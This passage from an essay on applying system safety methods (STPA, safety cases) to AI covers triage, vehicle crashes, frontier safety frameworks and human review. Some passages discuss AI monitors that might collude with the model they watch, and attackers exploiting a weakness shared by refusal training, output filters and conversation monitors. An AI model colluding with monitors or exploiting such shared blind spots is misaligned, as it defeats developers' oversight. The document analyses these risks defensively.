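Turning a hazard into a safety constraint is almost mechanical. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius rewrites a hazardous state the system could enter as a state it must not enter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a second layer of constraints on how people must detect the hazard and get the system out of it if the system enters that state anyway.

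Nobody can act on a constraint as general as that, though. The loss scenarios supply the details that turn it into a requirement, and each requirement needs an owner. For the hospital, the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Constraint | Requirement | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | No urgent patient may stay in the routine queue longer than their condition allows | A nurse examines each patient there within 20 minutes, before seeing the tool's score, and again every hour | Head nurse |
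| H1, if it happens anyway | Staff must find and move the patient in time | Any nurse may move a patient without approval, and wards report every case found late | Clinical director |
| H2 | Urgent patients must not wait longer than 15 minutes | A second doctor comes in when the wait passes 10 minutes | Duty manager |
| H3 | The hospital must not use a version that it has not tested | Staff run each update on last month's records before switching it on | Head of IT |

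The tool's reliability re-enters the analysis at this stage. If the hospital will accept at most 10 missed patients a year, and if the nurses really do catch 90%, the tool must catch at least 95%. This is still a requirement on a component, but it now follows from the hospital's limit on missed patients and depends on the nurses' recheck. The table shows that 95% would be too low if the recheck were cut.

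### Trials on AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* presents case studies of three very different kinds of AI. The first was a linear model, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates which premature babies are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before a doctor suspects it. The second was a Canadian project to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human approving each dose, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The third was the sort of image generator that artists use to sketch storyboards. Rismani carried out the analyses and the co-authors reviewed them. The sepsis analysis drew on a published paper and one meeting with the developer, the insulin analysis on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image generator analysis on eight interviews and a workshop with 15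 participants.

The four steps applied to all three systems, and finding unsafe control actions needed the least adjustment. The largest addition was a new class of loss scenario, seldom needed for a pump or a valve, in which retraining or wider use changes a model's abilities and the safeguards fail to keep up.

The sepsis model is the best example of what the method adds. One of its hazards was that a clinician misdiagnoses the baby. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a doctor who misread the alert or trusted it too much could still do harm. The control structure let the analysts trace such a misdiagnosis to several possible causes: a gap in the training data that the data collectors never heard about, a weakness in the model, or a doctor who does not understand what the alert means. Someone different is responsible for each cause, and some misdiagnoses will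 have more than one.

These cases show that a trained analyst can complete STPA on quite different AI systems and find hazards that a test of the model would not reveal. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon did not set out to measure whether the resulting requirements would prevent harm.

Public bodies may have more to gain than most from the first step alone. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise machine learning systems for public decisions, and compared the risks they described with those that system safety would lead one to expect. Four subjects were missing from the interviews: spelling out safety goals and constraints, designing with systemic factors in mind, developing a control structure for safety, and considering that systems tend to drift toward higher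 risk. Twelve people cannot represent a whole public sector, and practices they didn't mention may still exist. The study also used system safety as its standard, so the only shortcomings it could find were departures from system safety. Still, an agency probably cannot enforce a safety constraint that nobody there has stated.

Another Dutch case suggests what such an agency might have found. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* applies system safety methods to a model that a major city once used to help officials detect welfare fraud. It identifies five types of hazard that introducing the model could have caused, and examines whether tools that explain a model's output would have helped with each.

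### What practitioners made of it

Before the case studies, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about whether they would use such methods. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, and all the practitioners worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes. The answers are therefore first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, most of whom worked for large multinationals in North America.

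Their own practice at the time was improvised. They had no common definition of a risk, some ethics reviews were optional, and it was often unclear who had to act on what a review found, so they welcomed the structure of both methods. Several liked that STPA begins with what could happen to people. They thought an analyst using FMEA would miss the social context without already knowing the setting well.

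They were more doubtful that their employers would adopt either method. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, and one product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA, because many of them already knew something like FMEA and because STPA needs more coordination between teams. Some said they would want concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. A more basic obstacle, according to a research scientist, is that it is very difficult to get anyone to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. This would probably make STPA hard to carry out, but it may equally be a reason to do it, since a company that cannot model its own system is poorly placed to say who keeps it safe.

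### What the analysis yields for governance

Developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks. Many of these frameworks depend on capability thresholds. If a model proves able to do something dangerous, the company promises to add certain protections. Mylius noted in 2025 that the frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying risks, but described no systematic method.

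In his analysis, STPA can inform several parts of such a policy. Where a loss scenario depends on what the model can do, the company can use the scenario to decide where to set a threshold and what its tests of the model should measure. If a controller lacks the feedback to notice a hazard, the company needs monitoring. Some unsafe control actions require an emergency procedure prepared in advance. The results can also provide the structure of a safety case. Its main claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks down into claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those break down into claims about hazards, control actions and loss scenarios, until each branch ends in evidence for a particular safeguard. When a safeguard changes, the company can then see which claims to re-examine.

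Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and found causes the sketch had not covered, including organisational ones such as pressure to finish work. This was not a demanding test, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. Mylius recommends that companies run a small pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, record the cost and compare the results with what the company already knew.

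*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a workshop paper from June 2026, analyzes a whole company rather than one safeguard. The company is a generic AI developer that the researchers reconstructed from public documents. Alongside STPA, they used a method for finding gaps in a system's early design documents and another for finding how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to an accident.

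The first of these produced a list that a regulator could use directly, with about 50 items to settle before the published arrangements would be complete and consistent. The documents named no person or team responsible for some important duties, including assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model's use. They named someone who could widen a model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. The paper notes that a company may have such people without saying so publicly.

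STPA drew attention to delays. A safeguard can work as designed and still be useless if a warning sits in a queue or approval to act comes too late. The study of daily work identified gradual drift, in which staff grant exceptions, retire alarms that never go off and do not add reviewers as the work grows. Each change is reasonable but reduces the margin of safety. A document that describes a company's safeguards on a single date cannot reveal this drift, so the researchers want regulators to consider also asking for periodic figures, such as how long staff take to respond to an alarm. The researchers had no access to any developer's operating data, and they present the hazards as possible problems for a company to check.

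### STPA against the older methods

A fair comparison would give the same system to separate teams of similar skill, train each in one method, allow them equal time, and count how many of the system's real hazards each team found and how many false ones it added. The counting is the hardest part because someone has to know what the real hazards are. Simple counts can also mislead, because FMEA produces failure modes while STPA produces unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and a team can inflate either list by dividing its items more finely.

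Trials on AI offer thinner evidence. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon compared FMEA and STPA on image generators as part of the work behind their guideline. They concluded that STPA gave a more structured way to look for sources of harm and covered hazards arising from a company's development process and from the product around the model. Their summary of the comparison contains no numbers, and they went on to base their guideline on STPA.

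Google's trial is more concrete, though it studied the reliability of online services, not AI. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding and fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is useful evidence of how much work STPA takes, but weaker evidence that it works better than other methods. Mylius doesn't report a second team spending the same time on another method, and it is easier to see what would have prevented an incident after it has happened. One of the trial report's two authors, John Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

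The 2026 workshop paper sets aside fault trees and FMEA on principle, not because of a test. Fault trees assume failing parts and a clear triggering event, but a gradual loss of control may have neither. FMEA lists how each component can fail and is less suited to problems that arise between components. These reasons are sound for the kind of danger the paper addresses, but they carry less weight for a narrow tool whose main danger is a plain error, such as a wrong triage score. FMEA would find that error quickly and help a team rank it against other problems. Rismani and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary, and the triage example supports their view.

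### Objections

The results depend on who does the analysis. Analysts decide which losses count, where to draw the system boundary and what to include in the diagram, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that others with the same documents would plausibly have found a different set of hazards. It argues that STPA makes these judgements visible, so others can challenge them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon propose that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. They also want industry standards for what a good analysis contains.

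Both remedies help only if someone outside the project sees the work. A supplier of triage tools could draw the boundary around its software, leave out the nurses, follow all four steps correctly and report that the remaining hazards were under control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge this danger, since the method is flexible enough for analysts to leave out social factors as well as include them. They add that a diagram of commands and feedback represents collaboration and social influence poorly, even when the analyst is honest.

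The work is also slow. It takes expertise and many conversations, while AI companies may release several models in a year. Mylius replies that analysts can focus on the loss that matters most, reuse much of the control structure from one product to the next, and save money by catching problems before release. But even a narrow analysis first needs a detailed control structure, so starting takes considerable effort.

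Language models could do some of this work, because STPA divides a large question into many small ones. In the 2026 study, one instance of a model proposed loss scenarios, another sorted them into groups, and the researchers reviewed the output by hand. They warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider. When a company uses a model to search for the hazards of a closely related model, the two may also share blind spots.

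No analysis can prove that it is complete, but STPA allows a limited check. If the hospital's diagram contains six control actions, the four ways of going wrong produce 24 cells, and a reviewer can confirm that the analysts considered every one. The reviewer cannot confirm that the diagram includes every control action. If the analysts left out the ambulance crews who sometimes bring patients in past the triage desk, careful work on the 24 cells will not make up for the omission. Mylius argues that without a systematic method nobody can be very confident of having found every significant risk. That seems right, but it shows only that such a method is necessary for high confidence, not that it is sufficient. A long, orderly table may even make people overconfident.

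The strongest objection in the case of AI is that analysts often do not know what a new model can do, whereas an engineer analysing a garage door knows what its motor can do. Some practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues could not see how either method would work for a model with no defined use, or with very many. For the image generator, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon dealt with this by drawing one system boundary around the making and sharing of a particular storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the filters and the decision to publish can all be controlled. This is good advice for a company that builds a product on someone else's model, but the model's developer has to consider a great many such products, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

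The 2026 paper instead makes ignorance of the model's abilities part of the hazard. One of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual abilities. If they fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. This gives the company a clear duty under uncertainty, much as H3 does for the hospital. But the company can comply only if it can measure the model's abilities soon enough to act.

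Whether to build a system at all is a question that comes before any safety analysis, and Rismani and colleagues doubt that it can be answered with FMEA or STPA. Their example is software that guesses a person's gender. Either method might make such software slightly safer, but neither would address the objection that nobody should automate the guess.

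## Safety constraints, failure probabilities and safety cases

The third recommendation is to state safety as constraints that someone must enforce, and to be wary of claims that a failure is too unlikely to matter. AECL made such a claim with its one-in-a-hundred-billion figure for the Therac-25.

Dobbe uses a car crash to show what constraints offer instead. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had distinguished the trailer's white side from the bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods, and that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Dobbe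 draws two constraints from these findings. The car must prevent drivers from disengaging for long periods, and its vision system must either detect foreseeable situations such as a crossing truck or operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

An engineer can build to these constraints and a regulator can check them. The crash also shows how a calculated probability can understate risk. Multiplying the chance that Autopilot misses a truck by the chance that an attentive driver misses it would give too low a figure, because drivers pay less attention when Autopilot is driving.

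According to Dobbe, physical design, organisational rules, regulation and workplace culture can all enforce a safety constraint. Training a model lowers the probability of a dangerous output but does not rule it out, and in 2022 he knew of no workable, scalable way to build constraints into a learned model. He therefore wants fail-safes outside the model rather than relying on it alone.

### Leveson's distrust of probabilities

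In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system. The method suits pumps and valves, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure.

Failure probabilities work less well for systems that combine software and people. Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that the parts of these systems interact too much for analysts to study each part separately, and that the systems behave in too orderly a way for statistics alone. The danger from the Therac-25's editing fault depended on how fast operators typed, so it could grow as they gained experience, and a failure rate from the machine's first year would have been a poor guide to the rate in its third.

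Dobbe also objects that a single figure combines many dangerous scenarios without describing any of them or how to guard against them. For example, a hospital that knows its triage system fails once in 10,000 cases can't tell from that figure whether to hire a nurse or change the software.

Leveson also worries that nobody may be able to check the figure. In a 2014 email to a list of safety engineers (subject line *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*), she described meeting a European regulator who said he could not regulate without probabilistic assessment. The systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted companies' calculations that the systems would meet their targets. She asked how the regulators could tell whether a calculation was reasonable if they did not understand the design behind it, and by her account he had no answer.

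### Three safeguards and a shared cause

The most serious errors in such calculations often come from multiplying the probabilities of failures that are not independent. Suppose a developer protects a model with three safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, a filter that scans its answers, and a monitor that reviews whole conversations. Each misses one attack in 100. If they fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

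Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, such as a request in a language that none of them handles well. This happens in 5% of 1% of attacks, or 5 in 10,000. The probability that the other failures coincide is 0.0095 cubed, or less than one in a million, which barely affects the total. The three safeguards therefore fail together about 500 times as often as in the first calculation.

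| Safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | 5% | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Four | None | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Four | 5% | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely lowers the probability that the whole system fails, whereas cutting shared causes from 5% to 1% of each safeguard's failures reduces it to about a fifth. To lower it to two in a million, the developer would have to cut that share to one in 10,000.

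Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the problem, because each one misses one attack in 100 whether or not their failures share a cause. Testers would have to run the same attacks against all three together, and in 10,000 attempts they should see about five get through. Confirming the original claim of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million attempts without a single joint failure.

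The 5% figure is only an illustration, but safety engineers have long looked for shared causes of failure. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two kinds of shared failure. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a flood, brings down several parts at nearly the same time. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. They ask whether these ideas could help people judge the strength of AI guardrails.

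They seem relevant to the company in Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, where a language model works on sensitive code and several safeguards are meant to detect theft. One monitor is a second copy of the model being monitored, and the two might collude. The component that rewrites suspicious code is a copy of the other monitor, so a blind spot in that model would weaken two safeguards at once. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. Once they find a shared weakness, they can exploit it every time, so the average failure rate is no longer a good measure of the risk.

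The same dependence affects a target that McDermid and colleagues discuss. One level of protection in Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework at the time called for a safety case to keep incidents below a prescribed number. They point out that any number above zero would seem highly undesirable for harms as grave as a biological attack. They suggest that DeepMind could count an incident whenever a safeguard activates, because several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. A company could count activations, but a low count would show little if one flaw could disable all the safeguards.

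### The case for numbers

A safety constraint such as "the model must not help anyone attack a power grid" is clear, but every safeguard enforces it imperfectly. Whoever approves the system therefore has to decide how much protection is enough, and they accept some probability of failure even if they never write it down.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how to express that decision as a number. In its illustration, a system poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Other industries often set two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction, and between them the operator must take every reasonable precaution. A target can also be comparative, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe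 as a human driver.

Buhl and colleagues expect early AI assessments to use vaguer aims, or proxies such as capability thresholds, and think they should move toward measuring risk directly as methods improve. A capability threshold may show that a model can find security holes, but it doesn't measure how many people would misuse that ability or how often they would succeed. A risk estimate has to include both, so it can rise when a product gains a million users even if the model stays the same.

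An invented example shows how an analyst might build such an estimate. Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model in an attack that could kill 1,000 people. One in 100 gets past the safeguards, and one in 1,000 of those succeeds because of the model's help. Multiplying the three figures gives 2 in 10,000 a year, which is 2,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration. But all three figures are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one in five million to one in five a year.

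Despite its width, this range would settle the decision, because even the lowest figure is twice the limit. An overlooked scenario would not change that, since other routes to disaster could only add to the total. If the whole range had fallen below the limit, however, one overlooked scenario or shared cause could have put the true risk above it. Probabilistic assessment can therefore give stronger grounds for stopping a release than for approving one, although both decisions depend on the ranges being estimated honestly.

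Operating experience cannot provide the missing assurance when the limit is this low. At a constant rate of risk, 95% confidence that a system meets the one-in-ten-million limit would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. Any claim to meet the limit must therefore rest on a model of how accidents happen, which raises Leveson's question to the regulator again. Probabilities are more trustworthy at lower levels of the system, where people can measure them. The hospital, for example, could count how many of the triage tool's misses its nurses catch.

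### What a safety case contains

A developer can present both kinds of evidence in a safety case. In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components and illustrate each with a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. They use the example only to show the format and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

| Component | Purpose | Example for the chatbot |
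|---|---|---|
| Scope | States the conditions under which the case holds | Access through the developer's servers, an AI assistant that flags misuse to staff, and an allowance for a year of improvements |
| Objectives | Define "safe enough" | Less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives | The model lacks every ability on a list of dangerous ones |
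| Evidence | Supports each claim | Test results, expert consultation, and a report by outsiders who tried to misuse the model |

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The case must explain why the test results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just show that staff ran the standard tests. Unlike a frontier safety framework, a safety case covers a single system, and it must justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the company kept to them.

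Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for frontier AI partly because writing out an argument can expose its gaps and shows which conclusions to revisit when evidence changes, for instance after users learn to evade a safeguard. Their other main reason is flexibility. Experts don't yet know which measures would make AI safe enough, so detailed rules might require the wrong ones and be hard to change. A safety case lets developers, who know their systems best, choose their own methods and makes them responsible for showing that those methods work. The few companies at the frontier can probably afford to produce one.

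Those companies can support some safety arguments better than others. The simplest argument is that a model cannot cause serious harm, and developers already have ways to support it, though some are flawed. For a more capable model, developers need to argue that safeguards will control it, that it will not use its abilities to do harm, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these three arguments. By 2025, several companies already needed one of them for biological weapons risks.

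Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases because practice will improve the methods. But they advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

### Leveson's objections

That lack of evidence is one of four objections in Leveson's email, which summarises her case against adopting safety-case regulation in the United States. She had advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the way to make offshore drilling safer. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her views at length.

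Her first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team assigned to argue that its system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and she thinks reviewers have the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

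The next two concern regulators. If applicants can use any argument they like, regulators must be able to judge every kind, and Leveson doubts that many people could, herself included. Regulators also need time to do it. When she wrote, the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 offshore installations, while Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the number of staff matters less, but the shortage of expertise matters more because much of that expertise is inside the companies a regulator would have to challenge.

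Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation based on historical precedent, under which companies must follow set procedures. She notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent safety records without using safety cases. That advice is hard to apply to AI because rules based on precedent need a history of accidents and proven remedies, and frontier AI has little of either.

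Critics also complain that companies write safety cases after they have fixed the design, when a serious flaw is expensive to correct. In her slides in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues more broadly that safety efforts start too late and concentrate on compliance instead of building safety in. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reply that companies do not always wait until the end of development to produce them, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern.

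### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. The design had put fuel close to 400-degree pipes for more than 30 years.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds for a safety case shortly before the accident. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped prepare the safety case, and few there knew about it. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The safety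 case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where the fire broke out.

The review supports the charge of confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave's executive summary describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". He later called military safety cases in general "self-fulfilling prophesies" because people used them to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo his.

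The evidence is weaker on whether safety cases come too late. The Nimrod dated from the 1960s and had no safety case at the time, so one could only be reconstructed later. Haddon-Cave regarded such reconstructions as counterproductive, but a new system need not have this problem. One bad safety case also doesn't show that the format is at fault. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* points out that the review concluded a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

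Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors that their job is to manage risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that they be short and easy to understand, and that the people who operate and maintain the equipment have a major role in writing them.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime in the 1990s, thinks Leveson gave the Nimrod too much weight. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he also challenges her statement that offshore oil and some other industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates. She gave no source for it, and he says North Sea data do not support it. He would counter confirmation bias with a capable regulator who challenges every case. He adds that prescriptive rules also rest on an unproven claim that anyone who follows them will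 be safe. In his view, the American submarine fleet can rely on such rules because one organisation runs a few similar classes of vessel, while offshore installations vary widely.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the offshore regulations were having a positive effect, and saw evidence that risk had fallen substantially. But the HSE was evaluating its own regime, and the industry had made other changes after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Wilkinson accepts that the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from the effect of these changes, especially when major accidents are rare.

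Buhl and colleagues believe that an explicit argument makes weaknesses easier to spot, while Leveson fears that it leads reviewers to believe there are none. In the email exchange, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, proposed a narrower experiment that might help settle the question. Researchers could give reviewers the same flawed system with and without an explicit argument and count the flaws they find. Rae favoured safety cases in principle, but he compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour when everyone drives it at 50. He was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, used them properly and consistently.

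### Building doubt into the argument

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want people who write safety cases to counter confirmation bias by searching for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from its evidence. The writers record each defeater, then answer it with further evidence, change the claim or the system, or state that the doubt remains. They should stop only when they can find no credible doubt that would change the decision.

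For the three safeguards described earlier, a conventional case might cite a test of each one and multiply their failure rates to claim that an attack gets past all three once in a million attempts. A defeater would be that all three rely on the same language model, so their failures are not independent. To answer it, the developer would have to test the safeguards together or replace one with something that works differently. If nobody raised the defeater, the false assumption of independence could go unnoticed.

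This is a good reply to the criticism that safety cases only collect favourable evidence, but it does not remove the bias. People who believe in their system may list doubts they can easily answer. They may also list so many that the reader loses track of the important ones. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Bloomfield and Rushby's method therefore still needs reviewers who are independent of the developer and can add their own doubts.

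### Combining hazard analysis with safety cases

Hazard analysis can help with that search because it begins by asking how a system could cause a loss. Its results can supply the claims of a safety case, as Mylius proposed. They can also supply the defeaters, since a loss scenario describes specifically how a safeguard might fail. In the hospital example, a developer might claim that nurses recheck every patient in the routine queue. The scenario in which a manager closes the nurse's post after a software update gives a reviewer a concrete reason to doubt that claim.

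Safety work can also start earlier. McDermid and colleagues describe industries in which engineers use hazard analysis to shape the design, start the safety case early and revise it throughout the system's life. These engineers aim for designs in which no single failure can create a hazard. An AI developer could turn that aim into a constraint that no single flaw may disable more than one safeguard, and make a named team responsible for it. The developer could then test the safeguards together and use the estimated failure probabilities to measure how well people enforce the constraint, not as a substitute for it.

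Leveson and advocates of safety cases also disagree about regulation, and this dispute is harder to resolve. She wants regulators to prescribe procedures, while they want applicants to choose their own arguments. The two approaches can still be combined. Wilkinson points out that Britain and Australia use both for offshore oil and gas, following the inquiry into Piper Alpha. An AI regulator could prescribe a systematic hazard analysis, have people outside the project choose some of the losses it considers, and let the developer argue how its safeguards control the hazards. The developer would have less freedom to leave out awkward questions, and the regulator would not have to dictate technical answers that may soon be out of date.

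Neither method can make up for missing evidence. If nobody can tell whether a model will behave well when unobserved, a careful diagram of the argument only shows where evidence is missing. Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until they can make an adequate safety case for it.

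## Operators, organisations and blame

The fourth recommendation is to respond to operators' errors by examining the design of their work and organisations, rather than by assigning blame. It combines two of Leveson's lessons, that operators' errors are a product of their work environment and that blame is the enemy of safety. A sceptic might answer that some people are simply careless, and that a company can avoid responsibility by blaming "the system". Two crashes involving automated cars partly support both views.

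### Two drivers with little to do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign fault. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists two main causes of the Tesla crash near Williston: the truck driver failed to yield, and Joshua Brown, the Tesla's driver, was inattentive because he relied too much on Autopilot.

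Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, each time after a warning. He had at least 10.4 seconds to see the truck and did not react. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to his overreliance on it.

A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in March 2019 at Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car was again on Autopilot and that the driver neither braked nor swerved before it went under a crossing truck at 69 miles an hour. When a second driver makes the same fatal mistake in the same kind of car, it is reasonable to look for the cause in the car's design. But two crashes cannot show how much the design contributed without figures on how often drivers in other cars fail to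 notice a crossing truck.

Uber's case is better documented. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles, a Volvo fitted with the company's own driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

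| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman, then classifies her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Looking down towards her phone |
| 3.9 seconds | Comes out of a bend, still without a correct prediction of the woman's path | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now have seen the woman |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, and holds off braking for one second in case of a false alarm | Looks up with about a second left |
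| 0.2 seconds | Does not brake hard, because its design reserves hard braking for crashes it can prevent | Begins to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It also had no way to represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operator training covered jaywalking, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

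Uber had also removed several safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, the company cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The division had no dedicated safety manager and had given the job to its head of operations, who had no experience of managing safety.

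The operator's conduct still mattered. She was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Leveson's lesson is more useful as advice about what to change than about whom to blame. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, left the Volvo's braking on, and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. Some of these changes might have prevented the crash in Tempe, or made it less severe, even if the same operator had brought her phone.

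### Three principles for shared control

Dobbe cites three of Leveson's principles for designing systems that people and automation control together. *Redundant paths* give the operator several ways to keep the system safe, so that one error cannot block them all. *Incremental control* lets the operator act in small steps, with enough time and feedback to judge each one. *Error tolerance* lets the operator see and correct reversible errors before they cause harm.

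Uber's test car fell short on all three. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled and there was no second operator, so nothing else could stop the car when the operator's attention lapsed. The design required her to act with barely a second left, too late for a gradual response. A driver who looks away from the road can correct the error in the first few seconds, but nothing in the car alerted her to it.

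The principles apply equally to an AI agent that edits a company's customer records. Suppose it proposes 5,000 changes and an employee must approve or reject them together. One careless click could then corrupt the records. A safer design would greatly reduce the damage from the same mistake by applying the changes to a copy, releasing them in batches of 50, keeping the old version for a month, and letting a second person halt the run.

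### What a human reviewer needs

Lawmakers and companies often respond to worries about AI by making a person responsible for checking its output. In system safety terms, this reviewer is a controller and, like any controller, needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process and a model of it.

In a hypothetical welfare office, software flags 200 claims a day as possible fraud and one caseworker decides whether to stop the payments. She needs to see the claimant's file as well as the risk score, and preferably to form an opinion before seeing the score. She also needs to know which kinds of claimant the software tends to misjudge and what a stopped payment does to a household. Her employer must let her overrule the software without justifying herself each time. Uncertainty about who has final authority can also be dangerous. Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision in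 which the key question was whether pilots had to follow an automatic collision-warning system or a controller could override it.

The caseworker also has little time, since an eight-hour day gives her 2.4 minutes per claim. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can do 32 a day, and the office would need seven caseworkers to check every claim. A single caseworker can sign every decision but properly check very few. Dobbe cites research by Amba Kak and Ben Green, who warn that human oversight has given shallow protection in the past and may serve to "rubber stamp" harmful uses of AI.

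More staff would not fully solve the problem, because reviewers who seldom find a mistake may check less carefully, like the nurses rechecking a very accurate triage tool. The NTSB, drawing on earlier research, calls this automation complacency. An employer could measure the effect by slipping claims known to be honest into the queue and counting how many the caseworker clears.

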